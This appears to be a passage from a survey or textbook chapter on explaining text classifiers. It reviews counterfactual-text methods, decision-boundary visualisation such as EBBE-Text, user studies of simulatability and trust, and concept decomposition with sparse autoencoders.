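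After the search, XPROAX keeps the closest texts of each class. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from the words in these texts, giving closer texts more weight. The linear model scores both the words in x and words that occur only in the generated texts. For "would not recommend", one such word is "definitely", which changes the prediction from negative to positive when it replaces "not".

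### What XPROAX found in short reviews

Cai and colleagues tested the method on Yelp reviews of at most 16 words and on the titles of Amazon reviews. The classifiers were random forests (which combine many decision trees) and recurrent networks. They compared the method with LIME, a widely used method that randomly deletes words from x, and with XSPELLS, which picks random points in an autoencoder's space.

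For the comparison, they edited each text as the explanation suggested, deleting words that supported the prediction and inserting words that counted against it. They then measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A baseline deleted up to three random words and inserted one word with a strong opposite sentiment.

| Texts and classifier | Baseline | LIME | XSPELLS | XPROAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
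| Yelp, random forest | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Yelp, recurrent network | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Amazon, random forest | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Amazon, recurrent network | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

XPROAX produced the largest fall every time, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the test gives XPROAX an advantage over LIME because it can supply words that are not in x. Per inserted or deleted word, LIME did better on the Yelp reviews with the recurrent network (0.35 against 0.30). The test also does not measure whether the edited text still makes sense or means roughly the same.

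In one example, the random forest classified "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. XPROAX generated almost the same sentence without the negation, and the prediction stayed positive. Replacing "n't" with "not" made it negative. The classifier therefore missed the negation when it was written as "n't", a fault that a developer could look for in other reviews.

### Finding a boundary point by bisection

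XPROAX fits its linear model to texts around x. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues instead fit one around a point on the boundary (*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, 2020). They argue that users care about what would change the decision, and that predicted probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Probabilities can also combine the influence of several nearby parts of the boundary.

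Their method first selects the training examples of the other class that are closest to x. It then uses bisection to find the boundary on the line from x to each example. It classifies the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different predictions, and repeats.

Suppose the boundary lies 30% of the way from x to the other example. The midpoint is in the other class, so the boundary lies between 0 and 50%. The point at 25% is in the same class as x, which narrows the range to 25% to 50%, and the point at 37.5% is in the other class, which narrows it to 25% to 37.5%. Ten steps locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length. With a linear head, bisection in the representation space is unnecessary because the crossing can be calculated directly from the two scores.

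The nearest crossing found this way is usually farther from the text than the nearest point on the boundary. In the earlier worked example, the weights were (3, 4), the bias was −5 and a text at (1, 1) lay 0.4 from the boundary. If the nearest text of the other class is at (0, 1), the line between them crosses the boundary at (1/3, 1), which is 0.67 from (1, 1).

To correct for this, the method creates artificial points on both sides of the boundary around the crossing, classifies them and fits a logistic regression to the results. In the example, the fitted weights would point in the direction of (3, 4). Moving from the text in the opposite direction reaches the boundary after 0.4, which is the true distance. The method tries several sizes for the cloud of points and keeps the one whose fitted direction gives the shortest route to the boundary.

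The method generates the cloud by moving the crossing up and down along each coordinate and taking random weighted averages of the resulting points. This avoids filling a high-dimensional sphere with samples, because the number needed would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

For images, Vlassopoulos and colleagues carried out the search in an autoencoder's space and described the result using attributes chosen by the user, such as whether a person is smiling. They trained a separate model for each attribute on labelled examples to recognise it in the autoencoder's vectors. They did not test the method on text, but a comparable attribute for reviews might be whether the customer mentions a late delivery.

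Their main test used artificial pictures of flowers, whose class depended on two known flat boundaries. On 50 test images, the direction found by their method had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the direction of the nearest true boundary, where 1 means identical. A variant of LIME scored 0.57. But on photographs of celebrities, the two methods found boundaries at almost the same distance, 2.0 and 2.1. They also showed that the classifier, which was meant to recognise smiling women, was sensitive to blurred images and open mouths.

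### Changing one attribute in the representation space

A user may want to know what a classifier would predict if a biography described a woman instead of a man. Rewriting the biography can be difficult when many of its details are associated with gender. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change BERT's vector for the biography without producing a new text.

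The method splits the vector x into x∥, which contains the information a linear classifier could use to recognise the attribute, and x⊥, which contains everything else. For an attribute with two values, x∥ lies along a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of the texts with each value.

The method leaves x⊥ unchanged and replaces x∥ with the value expected for a text of the other group. A linear regression on that group's texts supplies the expected value:

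x∥(z) = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

Here z is the new value of the attribute, and W(z) and b(z) are the regression's coefficients.

Suppose both parts are single numbers and a man's biography has x∥ = 1.8 and x⊥ = 1. The regressions predict x∥ as 1 + 0.5x⊥ for men and −1 + 0.5x⊥ for women, so the counterfactual vector for a woman has x∥ = −0.5 and x⊥ = 1. If the classifier's score is x∥ + x⊥ − 1, the score falls from 1.8 to −0.5 and the changed vector crosses the boundary.

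Part of this fall has nothing to do with gender. For a man with x⊥ = 1, the regression predicts x∥ = 1.5, so replacing the original 1.8 with this prediction would alone lower the score by 0.3. Comparing the counterfactual vectors for both values of the attribute would remove this effect and leave a difference of 2.0.

Lemberger and Saillenfest tested the method against rewritten texts from a synthetic dataset on moods, in which programs had replaced names and pronouns to alter a person's gender or race. The classifier gave the changed vector and the rewritten text the same label in about 83% of cases when mood was unrelated to gender or race. When the training data linked them, agreement fell to 72% for gender and 74% for race. The method was therefore less reliable for biased classifiers, which users would most want to examine.

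They also used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food. The table shows the average rise, in stars, in the predicted rating when that opinion changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Rewritten reviews | Changed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

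Lemberger and Saillenfest consider the two sets of results well aligned. Both give the same ranking, but the changed vectors overestimate the effect of service by almost half.

Researchers searched nearly 400,000 biographies for occupations that the classifier recognised only after the gender in a biography's vector was changed. Of the male interior designers it classified correctly after the change to female, it had classified 38% as architects from their original vectors. The method found eight of the ten pairs of confused occupations that an earlier study had identified by swapping gendered words in the texts.

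### When a vector has no text

In the methods that work with vectors, a vector on or near the boundary may not correspond to any sensible text. Delaforge and colleagues calculate a boundary point for every review but show no text for it, and they leave generating texts on the boundary to future work.

A decoder does not solve this problem, because it returns words for any vector, including one far from all the texts it learned from. For the sentence about the fries, one of XPROAX's counterfactual texts was a marker for an unknown word followed by "do n't be anybody back". The classifier labelled this fragment negative, but that is weak evidence of how it treats real reviews. XSPELLS produced fragments such as "every i may". Cai and colleagues expect longer texts to be harder still.

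The decoded text's embedding may also differ from the vector given to the decoder. Suppose a developer trains a decoder for the classifier's own embeddings and gives it a point on the boundary, where the score is zero. The decoder returns a sensible sentence, "The book came in fair condition", but the classifier gives that sentence a score of 0.6, so it is not on the boundary.

Encoding the decoded text again is therefore a useful check. Vlassopoulos and colleagues ran a similar check on images, measuring how often an image kept its predicted class after passing through the autoencoder. The share was 90% for the flowers and 91% for the celebrities. Without a special adjustment to the training, it would have been 74% for the flowers. The researchers did not explain the roughly one in ten images whose class changed, because the method would have described the boundary around a different prediction.

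A classifier's embeddings are especially hard to decode. They only need to preserve information that helps with classification, so reviews of a novel and of a kettle may have nearly the same vector, and the decoder can't reliably recover the missing details. Training also tends to move texts away from the boundary, which leaves the decoder with few examples there. Both problems should be smaller in networks that also reconstruct their input.

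Lemberger and Saillenfest avoid decoding by giving the changed vector directly to the classifier. This measures the effect of an attribute, but the user has no text to read and cannot judge whether the vector represents a plausible person. For single words, Lemberger and Saillenfest could look up the real word nearest to the changed vector. When they changed the gender of "bridesmaids", they got "groomsmen". The same search for a whole review would return the nearest real review, which usually differs from the original in many other ways.

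### Editing the words directly

Searching directly among texts requires no decoding. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, start with the original text and change it one word at a time until the classifier assigns it to the desired class.

At each step, the program TCE-SEARCH can delete a word or use a language model to replace or insert one. The language model was trained on texts of the desired class, so its suggestions tend to move the text towards that class. TCE-SEARCH can also substitute words typical of that class and, for sentiment classification, antonyms.

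To choose which version to change next, it calculates

f = (1 − a) g + a h

Here g is the distance from the original text, for example the share of words changed, and h measures how far the probability of the desired class is from the required value. The program next takes the version with the lowest f. The weight a starts at 1, so the program first looks for any version that changes the class. It then halves a and searches again, which gives more importance to staying close to the original. If it runs out of time, it returns the closest solution so far or, if it has found none, a real text of the desired class from the training set.

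To filter out implausible versions, a second language model measures how surprising each text is, and the program discards any version whose value exceeds 1.5 times that of the original. Because the limit depends on the original, a clumsy original allows clumsier changes. A sentence can also pass even if its parts hardly fit together. In one example, "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" becomes negative when "entertaining" replaces "dull". The result is grammatical, but a reviewer who praised the animation would be unlikely to write it.

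### Counterfactual texts from current language models

Recent work often uses a large language model to rewrite the text. The model usually produces fluent sentences, which addresses the most obvious weakness of text decoded from vectors. *LIME-LLM* (2026), for example, replaces the broken texts that random deletion creates with fluent counterfactuals.

A fluent rewrite of a text may not change the classifier's prediction. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) prompts GPT-4o to reverse a sentence's true sentiment with as few changes as possible, so that "I love this movie" becomes "I dislike this movie". A faulty classifier might still give both sentences the same label, so only running it on the new sentence shows whether that sentence lies across the boundary.

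*FitCF* (2025) gives the language model more information about the classifier by including the predicted class and a list of words that may have led to it in the instructions. A fuller version adds examples of original texts with their edited counterparts. If the list is wrong, the model may edit the wrong part of the text.

In other studies, the language model is also the classifier. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) has the model classify a film review, edit it to reverse the prediction and then classify the edited version. The model also picks the three most important words in the original and may revise its choice after seeing both versions. The second classification is essential for checking that the edit reversed the prediction, because the model's own claim is not evidence that it did.

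The edits may also be larger than necessary. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a model asked to make minimal changes to a negative review. The review said the film was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", and the model changed this to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". It replaced all three criticisms, although replacing one or two might have been enough.

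A user can find out which replacements change the prediction by testing every combination. Three possible replacements give eight versions of the sentence, including the original and the full rewrite. If replacing only "dull" with "engaging" changes the prediction, the original and the edited version form a pair on either side of the boundary that differs in a single word. If the prediction changes only when all three criticisms are replaced, no single phrase determines it.

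*iFlip* (2026) repeats the rewriting over several rounds, with feedback on the previous attempt. More rounds do not always help. In one example, the classifier had to judge whether a sentence contradicts a description of a man in a robe making designs on the ground. The original sentence repeated most of the description, and the classifier called the relation neutral. In the second round, the language model wrote that the man was cleaning a carpet indoors, and the prediction changed to contradiction. In the third, it added the man in the robe again, and the prediction returned to neutral. The fourth version was much longer and still neutral. A program that kept only the final version would have lost the successful second one. However, the second version had replaced most of the original sentence, so it revealed little about which words mattered.

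## Whether these pictures explain why the model decides as it does

A picture of the boundary shows where a classifier places a text. Whether it also explains the prediction depends on four premises:

1. The picture preserves the geometry of the model's own representation space.
2. Texts that are close in that space are alike in what matters to the model.
3. What differs between two close texts with opposite predictions is what the model responded to.
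4. People who study the picture understand the model better.

Even if the first three are true, users may be unable to predict what the model will do with a new text, and may wrongly feel that they understand the model.

### The picture and the model's geometry

There is good reason to think the first premise holds for EBBE-Text. Delaforge and colleagues point out that several earlier tools drew the boundary in the input space, whereas theirs uses the space that the network constructs. They state that the distances to the boundary are exact and that the links between texts are meaningful. With a linear head, the plotted distances are exact up to a constant factor. The links come from the full representation space, so they avoid the distortion of a two-dimensional map.

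But the distances to the boundary and the links between texts that the drawing shows are only a small part of the geometry. A locality of 100 texts has 100 distances to the boundary and 4,950 distances between pairs of texts. With four neighbours per text, the drawing contains at most 400 links. It doesn't give their lengths, and its vertical positions have no unit.

A defender can reply that users need only the predicted class, the distance to the boundary and the nearest neighbours. The program could also print the true distance beside each link. The premise holds in this narrower form.

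However, the picture can show only why the head chose a class for a given embedding, not why the encoder produced that embedding. Suppose one review calls a book "good" and another calls it "not bad at all", and the encoder gives both nearly the same embedding. To do so, it had to process a negation in the second review but not in the first. The picture shows two neighbouring points, but not this difference in how the encoder reached them.

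### Likeness between neighbours

The second premise has a long history in explanation by example. A survey of such methods, *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), calls it essential to include the model in the measure of similarity, and one way to do this is to compare texts in the model's own space. For a linear head, closeness in that space limits how far two scores can differ:

|s₁ − s₂| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

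If the weight vector has length 2 and two texts' embeddings are 0.5 apart, their scores differ by at most 1. So if one text has a score of 3, the other must have a score of at least 2.

Two texts can be far apart and have the same score, so the inequality does not hold in reverse. As the stretching example showed, part of the distance between texts may affect no prediction but still help determine which texts are neighbours.

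Measuring distance only at right angles to the boundary would remove that part, but any two reviews with equal scores would then count as identical, as they do in the classifier's part of DeepView's distance. The survey also describes measures that give more weight to the input features most relevant to the network's prediction. These measures still compare the reviews' words, but they are reliable only if the relevance scores are accurate.

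Users also need to see why two texts count as similar. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they cannot understand why it is similar, and that degrees of similarity are hard to interpret. Both problems affect EBBE-Text, because the coordinates of its embeddings have no names.

One solution is to build a classifier that decides by closeness. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trained such a model on sentences from film reviews. It learns 40 typical points, or prototypes, for each class. The score of class c for a text x is

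f_c(x) = max exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)

Here g(x) is the text's embedding, and the maximum runs over the prototypes p of class c. The model therefore assigns the text the class of its nearest prototype. It was 80.6% accurate, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary network on the same data.

For this model, the second premise is true by design, but its explanations can still puzzle people. It classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the nearest prototype was a sentence praising a first-time director's handling of his screenplay. Hase and Bansal comment that users get no clear sense of why this prototype was the most similar. The change of design also gives the model a boundary made of many flat pieces, so EBBE-Text could no longer draw it with exact distances.

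### From a difference to a cause

The third premise is sound when two texts differ in a single word. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, only that word can explain a change in its prediction. But real neighbours usually differ in several ways. Five differences between two reviews allow 32 combinations, and the picture shows the predictions for only two of them.

The remedy is to change one thing in the text and classify it again, as Delaforge and colleagues did when they deleted a customer's complaint about a missing delivery. This also tests the encoder, because the edited text passes through the whole network.

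However, single edits can miss causes. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, note that several words in a review may support the same class. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "perfect" and scores 5. Deleting either word lowers the score to 3 and leaves the predicted class unchanged, but deleting both lowers it to −2 and changes the class. Recording the score instead of the class would reveal each word's effect, and deleting words in pairs would reveal their joint effect, although ten words already make 45 pairs.

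Hase and Bansal automated a series of edits that leads across the boundary. Their method, which they call Decision Boundary, works as follows:

1. Generate altered versions of the text and keep those that the classifier puts in the other class.
2. Choose the version with the fewest changed words. If several are tied, take the one whose embedding is closest to the original.
3. Make the changes one at a time. At each step, choose the remaining change that alters the difference between the two class scores the least.
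4. Show the user the text and the score difference at each step, or only the last four steps if there are more.

For the "bittersweet" sentence, the method found a negative version by replacing three words: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." This path consists of small edits to one sentence, whereas a path in EBBE-Text passes through real texts.

The order of the edits can affect which one seems decisive. Suppose a sentence has a score of 2. Edit A alone lowers it to 1.5, edit B alone lowers it to 1, and both together lower it to −1. The method makes edit A first, so the class changes at edit B. In the opposite order, it would change at edit A. A single path does not show that the class changes only when both edits are made.

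### What EBBE-Text's own studies measured

The fourth premise concerns people, so testing it requires a study with users. Delaforge and colleagues conducted two.

In the first, seven data science researchers rated the tool on a standard 21-item questionnaire for visualisations. Four specialised in visualisation and three in applying neural networks to language. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

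| Category | What it covers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Finding information quickly | 6.09 |
| Insight | Answering questions and making discoveries | 5.89 |
| Confidence | Avoiding wrong inferences, learning about the subject, understanding data quality | 5.44 |
| Essence | Getting an overall picture of the data | 5.11 |

Delaforge and colleagues consider the low rating for essence understandable because the tool is meant for local explanations. The question about understanding data quality received the lowest rating of any question, 4.67. This is surprising because some of the clearest discoveries in the case studies were wrong labels.

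In the second study, 21 master's students answered 23 multiple-choice questions about a display of Amazon reviews. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% correct on average. Delaforge and colleagues grouped the questions by the seven functions the tool is supposed to provide, and some questions counted towards more than one function.

| Function | Questions | Correct answers |
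|---|---|---|
| Compare localities | 3 | 90% |
| Show the boundary and distances to it | 9 | 85% |
| Show relevant words and their influence | 5 | 77% |
| Show prediction scores and error tables | 2 | 76% |
| Classify a text that the user enters | 1 | 71% |
| Show neighbours and paths to the boundary | 6 | 70% |
| Locate a text on the two-dimensional maps | 2 | 64% |

The students could read most of the display, presumably after little practice. When asked to count the neighbours nearer the boundary than a selected text, they confused that text with a neighbour farther away, which exposed a design fault. Delaforge and colleagues have since added a black circle around the selected text.

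They also report that the answers to every question differed significantly from an even spread over the four options. This rules out random guessing but does not show that students understood the question, because the answers would also be uneven if most students chose the same wrong option.

Neither study asked participants to predict what the network would do with a new text. A student can see from the display that a review is close to the boundary without knowing which words put it there.

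### Hase and Bansal's test of prediction

Hase and Bansal measured whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output, an ability known as simulatability. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. After exclusions and some repeat sessions with different material, they had 39 usable tests. Some tests used film reviews, and others used tables of personal data, such as age and occupation, from which a network predicted income.

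There were two kinds of test. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and had to predict the model's output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one.

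The model classified half of the inputs correctly, so a participant who always gave the true label would match the model's prediction only half the time. The explained examples were separate from the inputs participants were tested on, so an explanation could not give away the answer.

For film reviews, participants were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. The table shows how each kind of explanation changed that percentage, with both tests combined.

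| Explanation | Answers | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for five words) | 190 | +1.0 | −8.6 to 10.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor (words that make the prediction very likely) | 181 | +1.7 | −7.7 to 11.1 | 3.86 |
| Nearest prototype | 223 | +3.7 | −6.0 to 13.4 | 4.45 |
| Decision Boundary path | 230 | −1.9 | −15.2 to 11.3 | 3.85 |
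| All four together | 320 | +3.8 | −7.3 to 14.9 | 4.47 |

Participants who saw paths across the boundary did slightly worse than before, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.756). The interval is so wide that the paths could have helped or harmed considerably. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the fourth premise.

It is also an imperfect test of EBBE-Text. The paths consisted of artificial sentences, many with word choices that no reviewer would make. Participants could not enter their own texts, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples.

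Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. They found no evidence that participants predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated the explanation higher. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in participants' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The experts' high ratings for EBBE-Text are therefore weak evidence that it helps people understand a network.

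### Later tests of prediction

Other researchers have since run similar tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes one in which 30 crowdworkers each read 60 film reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and predicted a classifier's output for the other 20. Workers who saw random explanations did best, predicting correctly 75% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw explanations from LIME and 69% for those who saw attention weights.

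In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants edit texts and see the new prediction at once, much as EBBE-Text's input form does. The 173 participants worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, they guessed the prediction, then tried to lower the classifier's confidence in it without changing the customer's opinion of the stay. They saw explanations for 20 training reviews but not for 10 test reviews. The table shows the results for BERT.

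| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose prediction participants reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients (scores for each word) | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear model that imitates BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 typical words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation reliably improved the guesses. All participants, including those given no explanations, could edit texts freely. They saw predictions for about 225 different texts on average, yet their guesses were only slightly better than chance. Editing a text shows how the model classifies the edited version, but people may not be able to infer a general rule from many such results.

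Participants could reverse 21.3% of predictions when shown the weights and 31.6% when also shown the list of typical words, compared with 12.4% without any explanation. The weights and the list both summarise BERT's behaviour over thousands of reviews, whereas LIME and integrated gradients explain one review at a time. This suggests that a boundary picture might be more useful beside a summary of the whole model. EBBE-Text's word list covers only one locality, although the program compares it with the whole collection.

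*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports a more recent test with a weaker design, using 20 beer reviews and 20 news texts. Participants saw an explanation of each text while predicting the model's output for it, so the explanation could reveal the answer. The models classified about 80% to 90% of these texts correctly, so a participant who ignored the explanation and gave the true label would also do well.

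Tests with people are expensive, so some researchers use language models as participants. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two problems with this. The first is that a language model can often predict the classifier's output without the explanation. Given only a description of the task and the class names, it matched the classifier's predictions more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so the language model must have matched at least 40% of the wrong ones.

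Explanations produced small gains with three of the four language models, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. The second problem appeared when Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1". The best explanation was then one that revealed the name of each class but gave the language model no information about how the classifier works. The language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently.

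None of these studies tested a drawing of the boundary with real texts around it. A fair test would give one group EBBE-Text and another group the same texts, predictions and scores in a plain list. Both groups would then predict the model's output for new texts, half of which it misclassifies. Each group would need to give about 1,400 independent answers for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 63% to 68%. Hase and Bansal had 230 answers for their boundary paths on film reviews.

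### Trust and faithfulness

Delaforge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether their explanations were justified or true. Their main aim was to increase users' trust in the network. They expect trust to grow when the network seems to behave like a human, for example when its few apparent mistakes turn out to be labelling errors. But their two studies did not measure trust in the network, and the questionnaire's "confidence" category concerns the visualisation.

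A faithful explanation can reduce users' trust in a classifier. In one example from Arora and colleagues, the highlighting suggested that the classifier associated the words "My" and "family" with fake reviews. If so, a faithful explanation would show that mentioning a family holiday counts against an honest customer, which is a good reason to trust the classifier less. Highlighting the review's complaint about rude staff instead would make the explanation seem more human, but it would be false.

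More trust is an improvement only if users become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose users accept 80% of a network's correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. If a picture raises these figures to 95% and 90%, users trust the network more but miss more of its errors. If the figures instead become 85% and 30%, users have learned when to doubt the network. Researchers who ask users only how much they trust the network could mistake the first result for a success.

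Users' trust also depends on which cases they choose to look at. Three reviews whose distances match a user's intuition make the network look sensible, but a user could find three such reviews even if the order of most others made no sense. A real test would be to choose the reviews at random and predict their order before looking at their distances.

### Explanations of retrained classifiers

An explanation may also depend on random differences in training. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on four collections of texts, using four pretrained encoders. The classifiers in each pair differed only in the random initial weights of the layers added to the encoder, and they gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of test texts.

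Zafar and colleagues then used four methods to rank the words or pieces of words in each text by importance. For texts on which the two classifiers agreed, they compared the top quarter of each ranking using the Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of items in both sets) / (number of items in either set)

Both classifiers labelled one sentence from a film review as positive. The first set for that sentence included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while the second included "heart" and "suspense". The two sets shared only "at" and "yarn" out of ten different items, so their similarity was 20%.

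The researchers also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose added layers had random weights. The table shows averages over all encoders and collections. Two random selections of a quarter of the words would have a similarity of about 14%.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and copy with random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
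| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

With the first three methods, the important words for a trained classifier were about as similar to its random copy's as to another trained classifier's. This may be partly because the copy kept the original encoder. Even so, a plausible list of words is not evidence that the method has found what the classifier learned about the task. Only SHAP, which measures the effect of removing different combinations of words, clearly distinguished the random copy from another trained classifier.

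Two networks can agree on nearly all test texts but rely on different words, especially if a text contains several words that support the same class. Their explanations could therefore differ even if each is faithful to its own network. In that case, neither would explain why texts of this kind are positive in general.

Zafar and colleagues tested word rankings rather than boundary pictures. A developer could apply their test to EBBE-Text by fine-tuning a classifier twice and comparing each text's four nearest neighbours. If the two runs shared two of the four neighbours, the Jaccard similarity would be 2/6, or 33%. Rotating the whole representation space would not affect the result, because it leaves all distances unchanged. If the encoder is frozen and the head is a single linear layer, the nearest neighbours cannot change, although their distances to the boundary can.

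### Naming what the score is made of

A boundary picture reduces each text to a score and a set of neighbours. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, try to break the embedding into parts that people can name. Their method, ClassifSAE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each embedding by a few active "concepts" and reconstructs the embedding from them:

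ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

In this formula, ĥ is the reconstruction, each d is a concept's direction in the space, each z is how active that concept is in the text, and c is a constant vector. At most ten concepts can be active in a text. A small classifier is trained at the same time to reproduce the language model's predictions from a subset of the concepts. This gathers the concepts relevant to the task in that subset, and the researchers keep 20. A penalty discourages concepts from being active in more than a tenth of the texts.

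If the embedding goes directly into a linear head, the score splits in the same way:

s = z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + w · c + b + w · (h − ĥ)

The last term is the part of the score that the concepts do not account for. The table gives invented values for two neighbouring reviews with opposite predictions.

| Part of the score | Review that praises the book | Review that adds that it never arrived |
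|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 0.6 | 0 |
| Good condition | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Missing item | 0 | −5.5 |
| Constant terms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Part that the concepts miss | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Score | 4.0 | −2.4 |

The scores differ by 6.4, and the missing item accounts for 5.5 of that difference. A boundary picture would show only the two scores and the link between the reviews. A decomposition like this could therefore strengthen the third premise, if the names are right.

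Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE on news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. They measured how often the prediction stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the embedding, and how often removing one active concept then changes the prediction. They also used a separate encoder to measure whether the sentences that activate a concept resemble each other. The table shows the averages for BERT.

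| Method | Predictions preserved | Predictions changed by removing a concept | Similarity of sentences (standardised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 |

ClassifSAE's concepts were the most coherent, but HI-Concept's had about three times as much influence on the predictions. Le Bail and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between influence and interpretability. Removing one of ClassifSAE's concepts left about 90% of predictions unchanged, possibly because other concepts supported the same class.

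The method finds directions, but someone still has to name them. A group of sentences may share a topic that the separate encoder detects, while the classifier responds to something else they have in common. Because the concepts are trained to reproduce predictions, they may also merely restate the classes, like the uninformative explanation that succeeded in Poché and colleagues' test. Le Bail and colleagues give examples of concepts that do more than this, such as separate ones for technology companies and for cybersecurity and spam.

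ClassifSAE's concepts were evaluated with automatic measures, so it is unknown whether they help people predict a classifier's decisions. Poché and colleagues' results for other concept methods are not encouraging. When the task was to distinguish biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an ordinary sparse autoencoder described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another method gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Language models given either set of concepts predicted the classifier's decisions with the same average accuracy, 71.2%.
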